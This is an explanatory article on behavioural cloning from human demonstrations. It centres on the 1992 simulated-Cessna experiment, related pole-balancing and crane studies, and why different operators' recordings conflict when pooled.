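# Behavioural cloning from human pilots and the problem of averaging their flights

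## What is behavioural cloning, and what had it done before 1992?

Behavioural cloning is a way of building an automatic controller by copying a person. Someone skilled at a task, such as flying an aircraft or operating a crane, performs it while a computer records the state of the machine and how the person uses the controls. A learning program then searches these records for rules that predict the person's actions, and the rules are used as an automatic controller, called a clone.

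In 1992 Claude Sammut, Scott Hurst, Dana Kedzier and Donald Michie applied the method to people flying a simulated Cessna. Their pilots flew the same flight plan so differently that the team built a separate clone for each one. Robotics researchers still argue over how a program should learn from teachers who do the same task differently, and these early flights help show why the problem is hard.

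Behavioural cloning is a form of imitation learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes methods that replicate behaviour directly, as cloning does, from methods that try to infer the objective behind the behaviour. Neither kind needs the numerical reward that a reinforcement learning program uses to improve by trial and error. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the training signal in imitation learning as the difference between what the learner does and what the expert did.

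### States, actions and the controls of an aircraft

The state of a system is its measured condition at one moment. For an aircraft, that includes airspeed, altitude, compass heading and the angle of the wings to the horizon. An action is a setting of the controls, and four controls matter for the flights described here.

The elevator is a hinged surface on the tail that controls pitch, the up-and-down tilt of the plane. Pulling back on the stick raises the nose, and pushing forward lowers it. Ailerons are hinged surfaces on the wings that move in opposite directions, so one wing rises while the other drops. This motion is called roll, which is why the 1992 paper calls the ailerons "rollers". Thrust is the power of the engine. Flaps extend from the back of the wings and give extra lift at low speed, which helps in taking off and landing.

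These controls work in different ways. Thrust and flaps stay where the pilot sets them, but a stick pushed to the left keeps the aircraft rolling until the pilot centres it again (Bain and Sammut, 2001, *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*). A pilot who wants a steady bank therefore pushes the stick briefly and lets go. The controls also interact, since a pilot making a sharp turn has to bank and pull on the elevator together.

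A demonstration, called a trace in older papers, is one recorded performance of the task by a person. Its trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through, with or without the actions. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. A pilot's habits amount to an unwritten policy, and the aim of cloning is to recover a usable version of it from demonstrations.

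### From recordings to a learning problem

Supervised learning is learning from examples labelled with the right answer. A program that sorts photographs, for instance, learns from pictures that people have already labelled. To put flying into this form, an experimenter samples the recording at many moments and, for each one, writes down the state as the example and the pilot's action as its label.

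Bratko, in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, describes behavioural cloning as recovering a function *y = f(x₁, x₂, …)*, where the *x*'s are state variables such as speed and angle and *y* is the action. The learning program receives many recorded values of the *x*'s and *y* and looks for an *f* whose predictions match the recorded actions as closely as possible. This *f* is the clone's policy. Santana still taught the method in much the same form in 2025, with the demonstrations combined into a single pool of state-action pairs and a neural network in place of *f*.

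Treating a trace as an unordered set of examples loses the sequence of events. That does no harm if the present state fully determines the right action, as it does for many physical systems. The present state may not determine a human operator's action. Bratko points out that people pursue one goal for a while and then switch to another, so two identical states can call for different actions depending on the operator's current goal, which the log does not record. Even so, every cloning study Bratko knew of treated its traces as unordered sets.

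### Decision trees and pruning

The 1992 team used decision trees for *f*. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in a predicted action. The first task in this line of research gives a small example. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart and can fall left or right, and the controller can only push the cart left or right.

Suppose a person has left 40 records of balancing the pole. In 20 of them the pole leaned left, and the person pushed left 19 times and right once, by mistake. In the other 20 it leaned right, and the person pushed right 16 times and left four times. All four left pushes came when the pole was already swinging back to the left too fast and needed braking. It was not swinging that fast in the other 16.

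A learning program builds the tree from the top. At each step it picks the available question that splits the records into the least mixed groups. A common measure of mixture is entropy, *H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*, where *p* is the share of left pushes in a group. Entropy is 0 when all the pushes are in the same direction and 1 when they divide evenly. The 40 records, with 23 left pushes and 17 right, have an entropy of 0.98. Splitting them by the direction of lean gives groups with entropies of 0.29 and 0.72, or 0.50 on average, which is a large reduction for one question. The program then repeats the search within each group. For the right-leaning records, a question about a fast leftward swing exactly separates the four braking pushes from the other 16.

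The slip remains. To reproduce it, the program would have to add questions that fence off the particular angle and speed at which the person's attention lapsed, and the tree would then repeat the mistake whenever the pole came through that spot. Pruning removes such branches. Bain and Sammut describe two ways of doing it: the program can decline to grow a branch that has too few records behind it, or it can grow the whole tree and cut back branches whose removal costs no accuracy. The pruned tree for the example is short enough to read at a glance:

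```
Is the pole leaning right?
    no:   push left
    yes:  Is it swinging left fast?
              yes:  push left
              no:   push right
```

Pruning can also remove a rare but essential action, because the counts don't distinguish it from a lapse. If the person had needed the braking push only once in the 40 records, a rule against branches with a single record would have deleted it along with the slip. C4.5, the program by Ross Quinlan that produced the flight clones, grows and prunes trees on these principles, with a refined version of the entropy measure.

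### Balancing a pole by imitation

Pole balancing suited early experimenters because it takes skill, yet four numbers describe its state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In 1960 P. E. K. Donaldson described a machine that learned the task by matching its output to the control signals of a person doing it.

Bernard Widrow and F. W. Smith followed in 1964 with Adaline, a trainable unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs one of two values depending on the sign of the total. They trained it on the pushes of a controller that was already balancing the pole, adjusting the weights until the unit produced the same pushes. In the late 1980s Tolat and Widrow replaced the four input numbers with images. The unit received two 5-by-11-pixel images of the pole, taken a tenth of a second apart, together with a teacher's choice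 of push. After 1,000 training cycles its error fell to 3.4 per cent.

Donald Michie, who led early research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, took a different approach to balancing the pole. In 1968 he and R. A. Chambers published BOXES, a program that divided the possible states into a couple of hundred compartments and learned by trial and error, without a teacher, which push to use in each. Their 1969 paper on "man-machine co-operation" added a person to the task, so that the program could draw on human decisions as well as its own failures.

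In 1990, Michie, Michael Bain and Jean Hayes-Michie ran the experiment that led directly to the flight simulator work. They recorded people controlling a simulated pole and cart, gave the logged states and pushes to a program that induces rules, and then used the rules to control the simulation. The rules balanced the pole more steadily than the people had, which became known as the clean-up effect. *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data* (Michie and Camacho, 1994) treats this stage as the validation of the method on a simple task before it was applied to aircraft. The validation was modest, since a pole controller makes only one decision, between two options.

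Meanwhile a separate group of researchers was using neural networks to imitate people. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights of the connections between them. The best-known example is ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau developed at Carnegie Mellon University from 1988 to steer a van. The network received camera images of the road and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained the first version on artificial road images, and by 1991 was training it on a few minutes of a person's driving. He also noticed that a competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, and so never shows the network how to get back there.

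ALVINN and the pole-balancing clones rest on the same idea, though ALVINN tackled a much harder perception problem. Their products also differ, because ALVINN's is a trained network, a large table of numbers from which a reader learns very little about driving.

### Why Michie wanted rules that people could read

Michie and Camacho start from the observation that people with a real-time control skill cannot ordinarily put it into words. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to say how. Michie's circle called such skills subcognitive, meaning that they run below the level a person can report on. This was a practical obstacle for anyone building expert systems, the programs of the time that worked from rules supplied by human specialists, because interviews could not produce rules that the specialist did not know. Rules might instead be learned from recordings of the specialist's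 performance, which would give an explicit description of a skill the specialist could not explain.

Bratko, who worked on cloning in Ljubljana, later ran an experiment that shows how hard it can be for people to describe a skill they have learned. Eight students learned to control a pole and cart that they saw only as four unlabelled bars on a screen. They had 150 attempts each, with the simulation slowed down eightfold. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill down as a computer program. They worked for about a week and produced many versions, typically about 30 lines long, but none completed the task. Yet control theory provides a one-line solution, which is to add up the four state variables with suitable weights and push according to the sign of the sum. The students reported that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of.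 They had also relied on how long a variable had been moving in one direction, which their programs could not take into account.

One of the two, Andrej Zalar, then applied behavioural cloning to his own performance. He recorded two careful demonstrations, gave ten seconds of each to a learning program, and pruned heavily to remove inconsistencies. This produced several successful controllers after a week of introspection had failed.

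The clone succeeded at the task but did not describe Zalar's skill. Bratko compared the two and found that the clone reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as Zalar did. It behaved more like the textbook controller than like Zalar. Bratko therefore separates two easily confused goals, good performance and transparency, and argues that precise numerical state variables are poorly suited to transparency because people do not perceive the world in those terms.

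When Bratko reduced the same recordings to signs, such as "leaning left" or "rotating right", and added the previous push as a fifth variable, the learned tree became much more recognisable. One of its rules was to keep pushing left while the pole is rotating left. But the simplification lost some of the detail that a working controller needs. The tree did not specify exactly when to reverse the push, and that timing determines where the cart ends up.

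Even an imperfect account of a skill could be useful. An engineer can correct a readable rule by hand if it produces an unwanted habit, and an instructor can teach an exceptional operator's methods to ordinary ones. *Simulator-mediated acquisition of a dynamic control skill* (Michie and Michie, 1998) discusses using stored models of a skill to coach learners on a simulator. Such a coach has to tell the trainee what to do next, what to watch for and what went wrong, and a sequence of correct actions is not enough for the last two.

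### Where the name comes from

Michie coined the term "behavioural cloning", according to people who worked with him. Bratko dates the phrase to a 1993 publication, and Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit Michie with both the method and its name. Michie used the term in 1995 for the "reconstruction of skills from human performance data". Later writers often cite other sources. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, for example, attributes the term to a 1996 publication by Bain and Sammut. The attribution to Michie is better because it comes from his own colleagues, and the 1993 and 1995 uses predate the 1996 publication. The method therefore probably did not yet have its name when Sammut's team recorded three people flying a simulator.

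## How was the 1992 flight experiment run, and what did it produce?

Flying is far more complex than pole balancing. A pilot operates four controls together, most of them continuously adjustable, and must use them differently at different stages of the flight.

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues described their experiment in *Learning to Fly*, a nine-page paper in the proceedings of the 1992 International Conference on Machine Learning. Sammut and Michael Bain described it again in 2001 and added figures for the size of the finished clones.

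### The simulator

The simulator came from Silicon Graphics, a maker of graphics workstations, which gave it away to show what its machines could draw. Gary Tarolli had started writing it there in 1983. According to *flight(6d)*, the company's 1987 manual page for the program, users could choose between a Boeing 747, three fighters and a two-seat Cessna 150 trainer. Sammut's team used only the Cessna. They had the source code, so they could add their own recording routines.

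The pilots flew with a mouse and a keyboard. Moving the mouse left or right worked the ailerons, and moving it forward or back worked the elevator. Keystrokes changed the thrust and flaps in fixed steps. The program did not simulate wind. The pilots did not use the rudder, a hinged surface on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Bain and Sammut explain that they disabled it in their later work because they had heard that the program simulated it incorrectly.

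Other users had noticed the same thing. In October 1991 Roy Smith complained in an online discussion that the rudder seemed to do nothing and that the only way to turn was to roll the aircraft and pull back on the stick. Several people with real flying experience agreed that the simulator was wrong. One pointed out that a real light aircraft starts to turn when it banks by 5°, while the simulated one flew straight on with a tilted horizon. Another found it very easy to over-control the aircraft with the mouse, and a third still could not land on the runway. The clones therefore learned to fly an inaccurate simulator, and it is doubtful how much of their skill would carry over to a real Cessna. The complaints also suggest that completing a circuit and landing in the simulator was difficult to learn.

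The simulator's timing was uneven as well. On each pass through its loop, the program read the controls, calculated the aircraft's new state from equations of motion and redrew the instruments. Other programs on the workstation also used the processor and could slow the loop, so the number of passes per second changed during a flight. When the loop slowed, the simulator lengthened the time step in its equations to keep the aircraft moving at a steady speed on the screen. But the autopilot could then act less often, so the same autopilot, starting from the same spot on the runway, could follow slightly different paths on two runs.

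### The flight plan and the pilots

Each flight began on the runway, with the aircraft facing north. The plan had seven stages:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Level out and keep going to a point 32,000 feet (about 10 km) from the start.
3. Turn right to a heading of about 330°.
4. At 42,000 feet north (about 13 km), start a left turn back towards the runway. The turn ends when the heading is between 140° and 180°.
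5. Line up with the runway, to within 5° of its heading and with the wings within 10° of level.
6. Descend, keeping in line.
7. Land.

Stage 3 of the plan makes sense if the simulator counted headings anticlockwise. In that case, 330° is 30° to the right of north, and headings increase during a left turn. On an ordinary compass, 330° is to the left of north, which makes stage 3 look like a mistake.

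The pilots could use the scenery instead of these numbers. In stage 3 they steered for a particular point in the scenery, and they began the stage 4 turn at the last of the grid lines drawn on the ground. For the descent, the team suggested that they pick an aiming point near the start of the runway. The clones could not see the scenery and received the aircraft's coordinates and instrument readings instead, so they worked from different information than the pilots did.

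Three pilots flew the plan 30 times each. Each flight produced up to 1,000 recorded control actions, and the full data set held about 90,000. The team kept each pilot's recordings separate to build one clone per pilot.

### From stick movements to training examples

The modified simulator wrote a record, which the team called an event, whenever the pilot changed a control. Each event held 15 readings of the aircraft's state along with the control settings. Some readings were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the aircraft was on the ground or had stalled. Others gave its angles, how fast those angles were changing, its airspeed and rate of climb, its position relative to the runway, its altitude and its remaining fuel.

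Recording only control changes kept the files small, but it left out many of the pilot's decisions to change nothing. A pilot who watched the instruments for 20 seconds and rightly decided to leave the controls alone produced no event. Most of the recorded examples of holding a control steady come from moments when the pilot was moving another one.

The next problem was reaction time. Suppose the nose drops and the pilot pulls back a second later. The training example should pair the pull with the moment the nose dropped, because that is when the clone will have to respond. But nobody could tell from a log what the pilot had reacted to. Bain and Sammut say that pilots take a second or more to respond to a sudden event, that this time varies a lot, and that pilots often prepare a response in advance because they anticipate where the aircraft is going.

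The team used a fixed delay as an approximation. The simulator stored recent states in a circular buffer, a block of memory in which each new entry replaces the oldest, and paired every action with an earlier state from the buffer. The delay was measured in passes through the loop, which ran unevenly, so the program also had to keep estimating how many passes made up a second. Shiraz and Sammut, in *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning*, followed the 1992 procedure in a later experiment with the same simulator and used a delay of one second in every stage. Only the readings of the aircraft's state came from the past, while the settings of the other controls were recorded as they were when the pilot acted.

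Pilots bank with a short push of the stick, and because the simulator recorded every change, it also logged the positions the stick passed through on the way out and back. A push to 3.0 and back might leave the values 0.8, 1.9, 3.0, 1.7, 0.6 and 0 in the file, although the pilot chose only 3.0 and 0. If all six had stayed in the data, small stick movements would have far outnumbered large ones, and the clone would have learned to make small movements when it needed large ones. A filter program therefore kept only the points where the stick was steady or had reached an extreme, which are the points where the derivative of its position passes through zero.

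C4.5, the tree-growing program, could predict only labels from a fixed list, but most of the control settings were numbers. The team therefore divided each control's range into named intervals, based on how often each pilot used each setting. For the elevator, "pitch up 1" was a gentle pull and "pitch up 5" a hard one. The intervals differed between pilots because a pull that was ordinary for one might be rare for another.

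Bain and Sammut see two weaknesses in this step. Badly placed boundaries give the clone controls that are too coarse or too fine. C4.5 also treats the labels as unordered, so if the pilot pulled back hard, predicting a slightly gentler pull counts as just as large an error as predicting a push forward. Urbančič and Bratko (1994), in *Learning to Control Dynamic Systems*, thought a regression tree would have suited the task better. Such a tree predicts a number instead of a label, and programs for growing one already existed.

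### Growing and pruning the trees

A pilot's goals change during a flight, so the team divided each pilot's data into the seven stages. For each stage they grew four trees, one each for the elevator, ailerons, thrust and flaps. A full flight therefore needed 28 trees per pilot, or 84 for the three pilots.

To grow an elevator tree, the team had C4.5 predict the elevator setting from the other columns. Those columns included the settings of the other three controls, so an elevator tree could include a test of the flaps setting. But C4.5 learned each tree separately, and nothing in the procedure checked whether the four trees would work well together.

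The amount of data varied greatly between stages. Bain and Sammut report that 30 take-offs supplied 1,804 examples, or about 60 per flight, while 30 landings supplied 8,428, or about 280 per flight. Each example came from a change to a control, so the pilots were evidently much busier during landings.

The recordings were full of lapses and corrections, and the team relied on pruning to remove them. They began with light pruning and tested the trees in the simulator. Then they pruned more heavily and tested again, until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft properly. Of the versions that worked, the last was the smallest and the easiest to read.

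This procedure tests how well a tree flies, which is a better measure than the share of the pilot's actions it predicts correctly. A tree could match the pilot on 95 per cent of events and still crash if the other 5 per cent included the final pull before touchdown.

### What people wrote by hand

A conversion program turned the finished trees into if-statements in the C programming language, and the team built these into the simulator. On each pass through the loop, the trees for the current stage gave a setting for each of the four controls.

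The team wrote the code that recognised the end of one stage and switched to the trees for the next, so the programmers set the route and the trees only handled the controls within each stage. Bain and Sammut justify this by saying that the pilots had also been told about the stages, so the learning program was only getting the same advantage. That is reasonable, but the advantage was large, because no clone had to learn when to turn for home or begin the descent.

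Two other pieces of hand-written code affected how the clones flew. The first delayed the autopilot's actions. In training, each action was paired with the state from about a second earlier, so the autopilot had to wait that long before applying an action. Otherwise it would have responded about a second sooner than the pilot had.

The second was a smoothing routine. A tree can switch from level to a hard pull in one pass of the loop, which would mean moving the stick at infinite speed. The autopilot therefore set each control to the average of the last several values, and averaging more values made the movements gentler. Sammut and colleagues found that a clone flew more smoothly than its pilot, the clean-up effect already known from pole balancing. They attributed this to pruning, though some of the smoothness presumably came from the averaging.

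### The take-off rule

One pilot's flights produced a very short elevator tree for take-off:

```
Is the nose more than 4° above the horizon?
    yes:  keep the stick level
    no:   Is the aircraft moving?
              no:   keep the stick level
              yes:  pull back hard (pitch up 5)
```

The elevator tree does not move the elevator while the Cessna stands on the runway. Once the thrust tree has opened the throttle and the aircraft starts to roll, the elevator tree outputs a hard pull until the nose has risen past 4°.

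The tree changes its output when the nose reaches 4°, but the built-in delay holds the stick back for a while longer, and the aircraft usually ends up at about 11°. Bain and Sammut report that the pilot usually reached a similar angle. The 4° in the tree is therefore about where the nose was shortly before the pilot eased off, and a trainee would be wrong to take it as the recommended angle of climb.

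The rule also contains no take-off speed and tests only whether the aircraft is moving. Beginners following *flight(6d)* wait until the airspeed indicator passes 50 knots before drawing the mouse back, which is how an instructor would explain it. Testing for movement was enough to get this aircraft off this runway, so C4.5 did not produce a rule closer to the textbook.

### How two trees made a turn

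The left turn in stage 4 needs more coordination, since the ailerons and elevator have to work together. The real trees for this stage were too complicated to print, and the team pruned them far beyond the usual point to get a version that readers could follow. The aileron tree then looked like this, with headings measured anticlockwise from north:

```
Has the heading passed 114°?
    yes:  roll gently right (right roll 1)
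    no:   Is the left bank more than 8°?
              yes:  centre the stick
              no:   roll firmly left (left roll 4)
```

The elevator tree has no test of the heading:

```
Is the left bank more than 2°?
    no:   keep the stick level
    yes:  Is it more than 10°?
              no:   pull back gently (pitch up 1)
              yes:  pull back a little harder (pitch up 2)
```

The table follows the two trees through a turn. The states are invented for illustration, and the delay is left out.

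| Heading | Left bank | Aileron tree | Elevator tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° right of north | 0° | roll firmly left | keep level |
| 25° right of north | 5° | roll firmly left | pull gently |
| 15° right of north | 9° | centre the stick | pull gently |
| 60° left of north | 14° | centre the stick | pull harder |
| 120° left of north | 14° | roll gently right | pull harder |
| 130° left of north | 1° | roll gently right | keep level |

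At first only the ailerons move. They bank the aircraft, and when the bank passes 2° the elevator tree responds by pulling back. The aircraft begins to turn. When the heading passes 114°, the aileron tree starts to level the wings, and the elevator eases off as the bank shrinks. C4.5 learned the two trees separately, and neither passes information to the other. They are coordinated because the aileron tree changes the bank angle, which the elevator tree takes as an input.

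The result shows how a skill that looks like a single action can come from separate rules controlling the same aircraft. But the last row of the table shows a weakness in the simplified version. Past 114°, the aileron tree rolls the aircraft to the right whatever its bank angle, so it would continue past level and bank the aircraft the other way. The hand-written code prevents this by ending the stage once the heading reaches 140° and switching to the trees for lining up. The fuller trees that flew the turn may have handled this part of it better.

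Read literally, the published rule would make the clone roll right from the start of the turn, because the initial heading of 330° is greater than 114. The rule works as Bain and Sammut explain it only if the program treated 330° as −30°, but their list of recorded variables gives headings from 0° to 360°.

### How well the clones flew

The method produced a working autopilot. It took off, flew all seven stages and landed safely, following a path close to that of the pilot it had learned from. The most obvious fault was in stage 2, where a learned rule let the aircraft climb too far when it should have been levelling out. The aircraft recovered, probably because stage 2 ends at a set distance from the start, not at a set height. The hand-written code moved on to the next stage as usual, and a later stage brought the aircraft back down.

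The result was much less satisfactory as a description of how to fly. Michie had wanted rules that people could read. The take-off tree above can be understood in a few seconds, but it was an exception. Bain and Sammut counted the lines of C code in the best clone and found 221 for the take-off stage and 8,542 for the landing. The landing rules were slightly longer than the list of 8,428 examples they came from. According to Bain and Sammut, counting lines of C exaggerates the size of the trees by a factor of less than two, but even half that length would mean a line of code for every two recorded events, so C4.5 had compressed the landing data very little.

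In a passage that Urbančič and Bratko quote, the 1992 team accept that a human expert could not understand the rules. They attribute this to the learning program, C4.5, which could use only the raw readings in the data. A pilot on final approach thinks about whether the aircraft is above or below the right line to the runway. C4.5 did not have that quantity and had to approximate it with many separate tests of altitude and distance.

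The evidence that the clones flew well is also thin. Sammut and colleagues printed the profiles of one flight by a pilot and one by an autopilot for readers to compare by eye. They gave no success rate over repeated runs, which is a serious gap because the simulator's uneven timing meant that a clone that landed once might not land the next time. The two profiles also cover only one pilot, although the team built clones of all three.

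The team pruned the trees until the autopilot failed, then went back to the last version that worked, so they already knew that the clone they kept could fly the flight plan. A fair test would have needed new flights after the pruning was finished.

*flight(6d)* describes how the simulator scored landings. Each good landing earned up to 100 points, with deductions for the place of touchdown, the rate of descent, and any roll, drift or heading error. A good landing had to be on the runway, with the wings level and a descent rate below 600 feet per minute. Comparing the scores of 30 landings by a clone with those of its pilot's own 30 would have provided much stronger evidence than a pair of curves.

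## Why did pilots flying the same plan produce such different data?

The flight plan fixed the route but let pilots decide most of how they flew it. It set no rate of climb, no bank angle for the turns and no speed for level flight. Some of its targets were loose, so a pilot could end the stage 4 turn at any heading between 140° and 180°. Two pilots could both follow the plan and still record different control movements.

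Some of this variation comes from lasting differences between pilots, such as a preferred method. The rest can arise between two flights by the same pilot, if their attention lapses or their intention changes. A log of states and actions includes both kinds of variation without distinguishing them.

### Two ways to hold an altitude

The pilots in the 1992 data differed most clearly in level flight. Sammut and colleagues reported that one pilot held altitude with the throttle, while the other two used the elevator. Both methods work because either control can increase lift. Raising the nose with the elevator makes the wings meet the air at a steeper angle, which produces more lift, though the aircraft loses speed as it climbs. Opening the throttle produces more lift by speeding the aircraft up, so it climbs without the pilot moving the stick.

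Suppose the aircraft is 50 feet too low. A pilot who controls height with the throttle adds thrust and keeps the stick level, while one who uses the elevator pulls back on the stick and leaves the thrust unchanged. Neither has made a mistake, so removing errors from the data would not remove the conflict. Once back at the right height, the first pilot has to reduce thrust and the second has to lower the nose. Their aircraft are now in different states, so their actions will differ from then on, even where their habits agree.

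Crane operators settle on different methods too. A container crane carries its load on a rope below a trolley, and the load swings whenever the trolley speeds up or slows down. In *Reconstructing Human Skill with Machine Learning*, Urbančič and Bratko (1994) studied how people learn to control a simulated crane. Suc and Bratko (1999), who later reused the recordings from that study, report in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* that the simulator had the dimensions and masses of the real cranes in the port of Koper.

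*Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes the training. Six volunteers saw only eight columns on a screen, six for the state variables and two for the controls, and did not know they were operating a crane. They used the arrow keys to bring the six state columns into their target zones as quickly as possible and hold them there for eight seconds. An attempt failed if any of the six went out of bounds or three minutes passed. Each volunteer made 200 attempts, which took eight to ten hours, and could not watch the others.

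All six volunteers eventually succeeded, but in very different styles. Some accelerated hard to save time and then had to cancel a large swing with delicate timing at the end. Others kept the swing small, took longer and failed less often. They were told to be fast, but not how much risk of failure a faster time was worth, so each had to decide. Suc and Bratko note that the cautious recordings were by far the most useful for building clones.

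The volunteers then met to compare methods and made 50 more attempts each. One man cut his best time from 75.64 to 56.84 seconds. He kept the same strategy and attributed the improvement to a single number he had not known before. A woman who had never developed a consistent strategy did not improve at all, and said that mixing her own way of working with someone else's instructions had confused her. These are only two cases, but they suggest that part of one person's method helps another person only if it fits with the rest of their method.

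### Delays, lapses and anticipation

Pilots flying the same plan will still produce different data if one of them reacts more slowly. To allow for reaction time, Sammut's team paired each action with an earlier state, using a fixed delay of 20 passes through the simulator's loop for two pilots and 40 for the third. These figures are rough, but a twofold difference among three people is large.

A slower reaction changes the size of an action as well as its timing. If the nose is dropping by 2° a second, a pilot who responds after one second has 2° to correct, while one who takes two seconds has 4° to correct and will probably pull harder. The slower pilot also notices the effect of the pull later, and may ease off only after the nose has risen too far. The pilot then has to push forward just to undo the pull, which adds another action to the log.

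Overcorrection of this kind can cause people to fail altogether. Nechyba and Xu, in *Human Skill Transfer*, asked about 20 people to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart by moving a mouse. Roughly three quarters failed, even after repeated attempts. The researchers attribute this mainly to people overreacting and to the program's limit on the force they could apply, which meant they could not always recover from an error.

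Inattention has a similar effect on a flight recording. A pilot who looks at the scenery for a few seconds while the altitude drifts has to make a bigger correction afterwards. The 1992 team did not count the lapses in their data, so readers can't tell from the paper whether one pilot was more careless than the others.

Anticipation has the opposite effect, placing an action before the event that explains it. There are many examples in the instructions crane operators gave when researchers asked them to describe their skill well enough to teach a beginner or write a control program. One operator, whose instructions Bratko quotes, gave exact values for the force on the trolley but timed the changes by feel. A typical step was to change the force "a little before the next minimum" of a reading that was swinging up and down. That minimum has not happened yet when the operator acts, and the instructions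 don't define "a little". Programs based on such descriptions never worked, which Bratko attributes to the operators not knowing exactly what they were doing.

Pilots also anticipate, for example by starting to level off before they reach the intended height. The 1992 method could not account for this because it applied the same delay to planned actions as to reactions to unexpected events.

### What the recordings left out

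Some of the variation looks random only because the recordings lack the information that would explain it. The log contains the aircraft's position, for example, but not the aiming point the pilot chose for the descent.

A small difference in aiming point can reverse the correct action. Suppose two pilots both want to descend at an angle of 3°, and both are 5,280 feet (1.6 km) from the start of the runway at a height of 290 feet. One aims at the start of the runway, which requires a height of 277 feet at that distance, so this pilot is too high and lowers the nose. The other aims 500 feet further along, which requires a height of 303 feet, so this pilot is too low and raises the nose. The log would show the same state followed by opposite actions. One pilot could produce the same conflict by aiming at different points on different days.

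Memory can similarly hide the reason for an action, because people may respond to what they did earlier as well as to the present state. Zalar, the student whose pole-balancing Bratko analysed, usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, while his clone switched almost as often as the program allowed. A controller that uses only the present state does not continue a push just because it has started one. The simplified rules that Bratko derived from the same recordings take the previous push into account and show how much it matters.

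When the pole is leaning left and swinging back towards upright, a student following the rules keeps pushing in the same direction as before. If that direction is left, the push continues only until shortly before the pole is upright. The correct push therefore depends on the previous one, even when the position and speed of both pole and cart are identical. One person using a consistent method produced all of these conflicting examples.

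The student could make the cart drift towards the middle of the track by reversing the push a little earlier on one side than on the other. Small differences in timing that look careless may therefore have been how he steered it.

The operator's current goal is even harder to record, because it exists only in the operator's head. Urbančič describes a second crane experiment, with a physical model and six volunteers who again practised without contact with one another. They had to set the load swinging until it reached 10° and then reduce the swing to less than 1°. During either part of the task, the rope might be at 5° and moving right. The operator then has to move the trolley one way to build up the swing and the other way to damp it. A log that didn't record the goal would contain both actions for the same state.

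The volunteers also organised their goals differently. Urbančič drew charts showing when each volunteer was moving the trolley, raising or lowering the load, and increasing or damping the swing. Two of them combined these activities in clearly different ways. After 70 trials the group discussed the charts and practised again. One volunteer became 20 per cent faster and another 13.5 per cent faster. A third could not improve and thought he was too used to his own way of working.

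In the 1992 experiment, dividing the flight into seven stages removed the largest conflicts between goals, but goals could still change within a stage. A pilot lining up with the runway might attend to the heading before the wings, or the reverse, and it would be impossible to tell which from the log.

### Comparing people with one another and with themselves

The 1992 paper documents two differences between pilots, in how they held altitude and in the delay that suited their data. It does not measure how much each pilot's 30 flights differed from one another, so readers cannot judge how much of the total variation came from having three pilots. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later made this kind of comparison for other tasks.

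In the pendulum study, five people managed to keep the pole up for more than 30 seconds, and Nechyba and Xu trained ten neural networks to imitate each of them. A sixth person learned the task with advice from one of these networks. To compare actions in the same states, Nechyba and Xu took a long recording of him and calculated the force each network would have applied at every moment. The typical gap between a network's force and his was 2.96 for the networks of the person whose network had advised him, and ranged from 3.23 to 6.95 for those of the other four. All five people could balance the pole, so several different responses to the same state were good enough. Some of the gap will be error in the networks, however, because they copy people imperfectly.

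Nechyba (1998), in *Learning and Validation of Human Control Strategies*, compared people's recordings directly. Six men in their mid-twenties drove a simulated car, using a mouse to steer and its buttons to accelerate and brake. After up to 15 minutes of practice, each man drove three winding 20 km roads as fast as he could without leaving the road. The table gives the average speed and the standard deviation of pedal force for the three roads in order. The names are pseudonyms.

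| Driver | Average speed (mph) | Variation in pedal force (thousand newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Larry | 71.8, 71.1, 73.7 | 2.41, 2.35, 2.35 |
| Curly | 63.1, 62.7, 64.0 | 2.43, 1.85, 1.37 |
| Moe | 70.8, 69.1, 71.5 | 3.26, 3.34, 3.14 |
| Groucho | 73.1, 71.9, 74.5 | 2.77, 2.62, 2.65 |
| Harpo | 66.8, 65.1, 69.8 | 3.83, 3.98, 3.76 |
| Zeppo | 52.3, 51.7, 56.1 | 1.48, 0.25, 0.34 |

Each driver's average speed varied by at most 5 mph from road to road, but the fastest driver was about 20 mph faster than the slowest. Larry and Moe drove at nearly the same speed, but Moe used the pedals much more forcefully. Zeppo seems to have changed his method after the first road, and on the other two he held the accelerator almost steady. Nechyba says two drivers in the simulator differed in kind, meaning that adjusting the strength of one driver's responses would not turn them into the other's.

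Averages like these ignore the order of events, so Nechyba also developed a measure of how alike two whole runs are. It uses hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence by assuming that the system moves between conditions nobody observes directly, each of which makes some observations more likely than others. The program fits one model to each run and calculates how well each model accounts for the other run. The similarity of runs 1 and 2 is

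*σ = √(P₁₂P₂₁ / P₁₁P₂₂)*

where *P₁₂* is the probability of run 1 under the model fitted to run 2, adjusted for the length of the run, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Two identical runs score 1, and runs with little in common score close to 0.

Runs by the same driver on different roads scored 0.69 on average, and runs by different drivers scored 0.16. The measure matched a run to the right driver in all 36 tests. A simpler statistical method, which compared the drivers' speeds and control settings but ignored their order, got nine wrong. Nechyba and Xu published the same approach in a journal article, *Stochastic similarity for validating human control strategy models* (1998).

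The differences were harder to see on a real road. Seven people drove a minivan from Pittsburgh to Grove City, 50 miles to the north, and back, with no instruction except to drive safely. The measure still matched every return trip to the right driver, but some pairs of different drivers scored almost 0.7. Nechyba had expected cautious driving to make individual styles less distinct. However, these scores are not strictly comparable with those from the simulator, because the minivan's recordings did not include the controls. The 1992 pilots were more like the simulator drivers, in that they faced a difficult task with no danger to themselves, which allows individual styles to differ widely.

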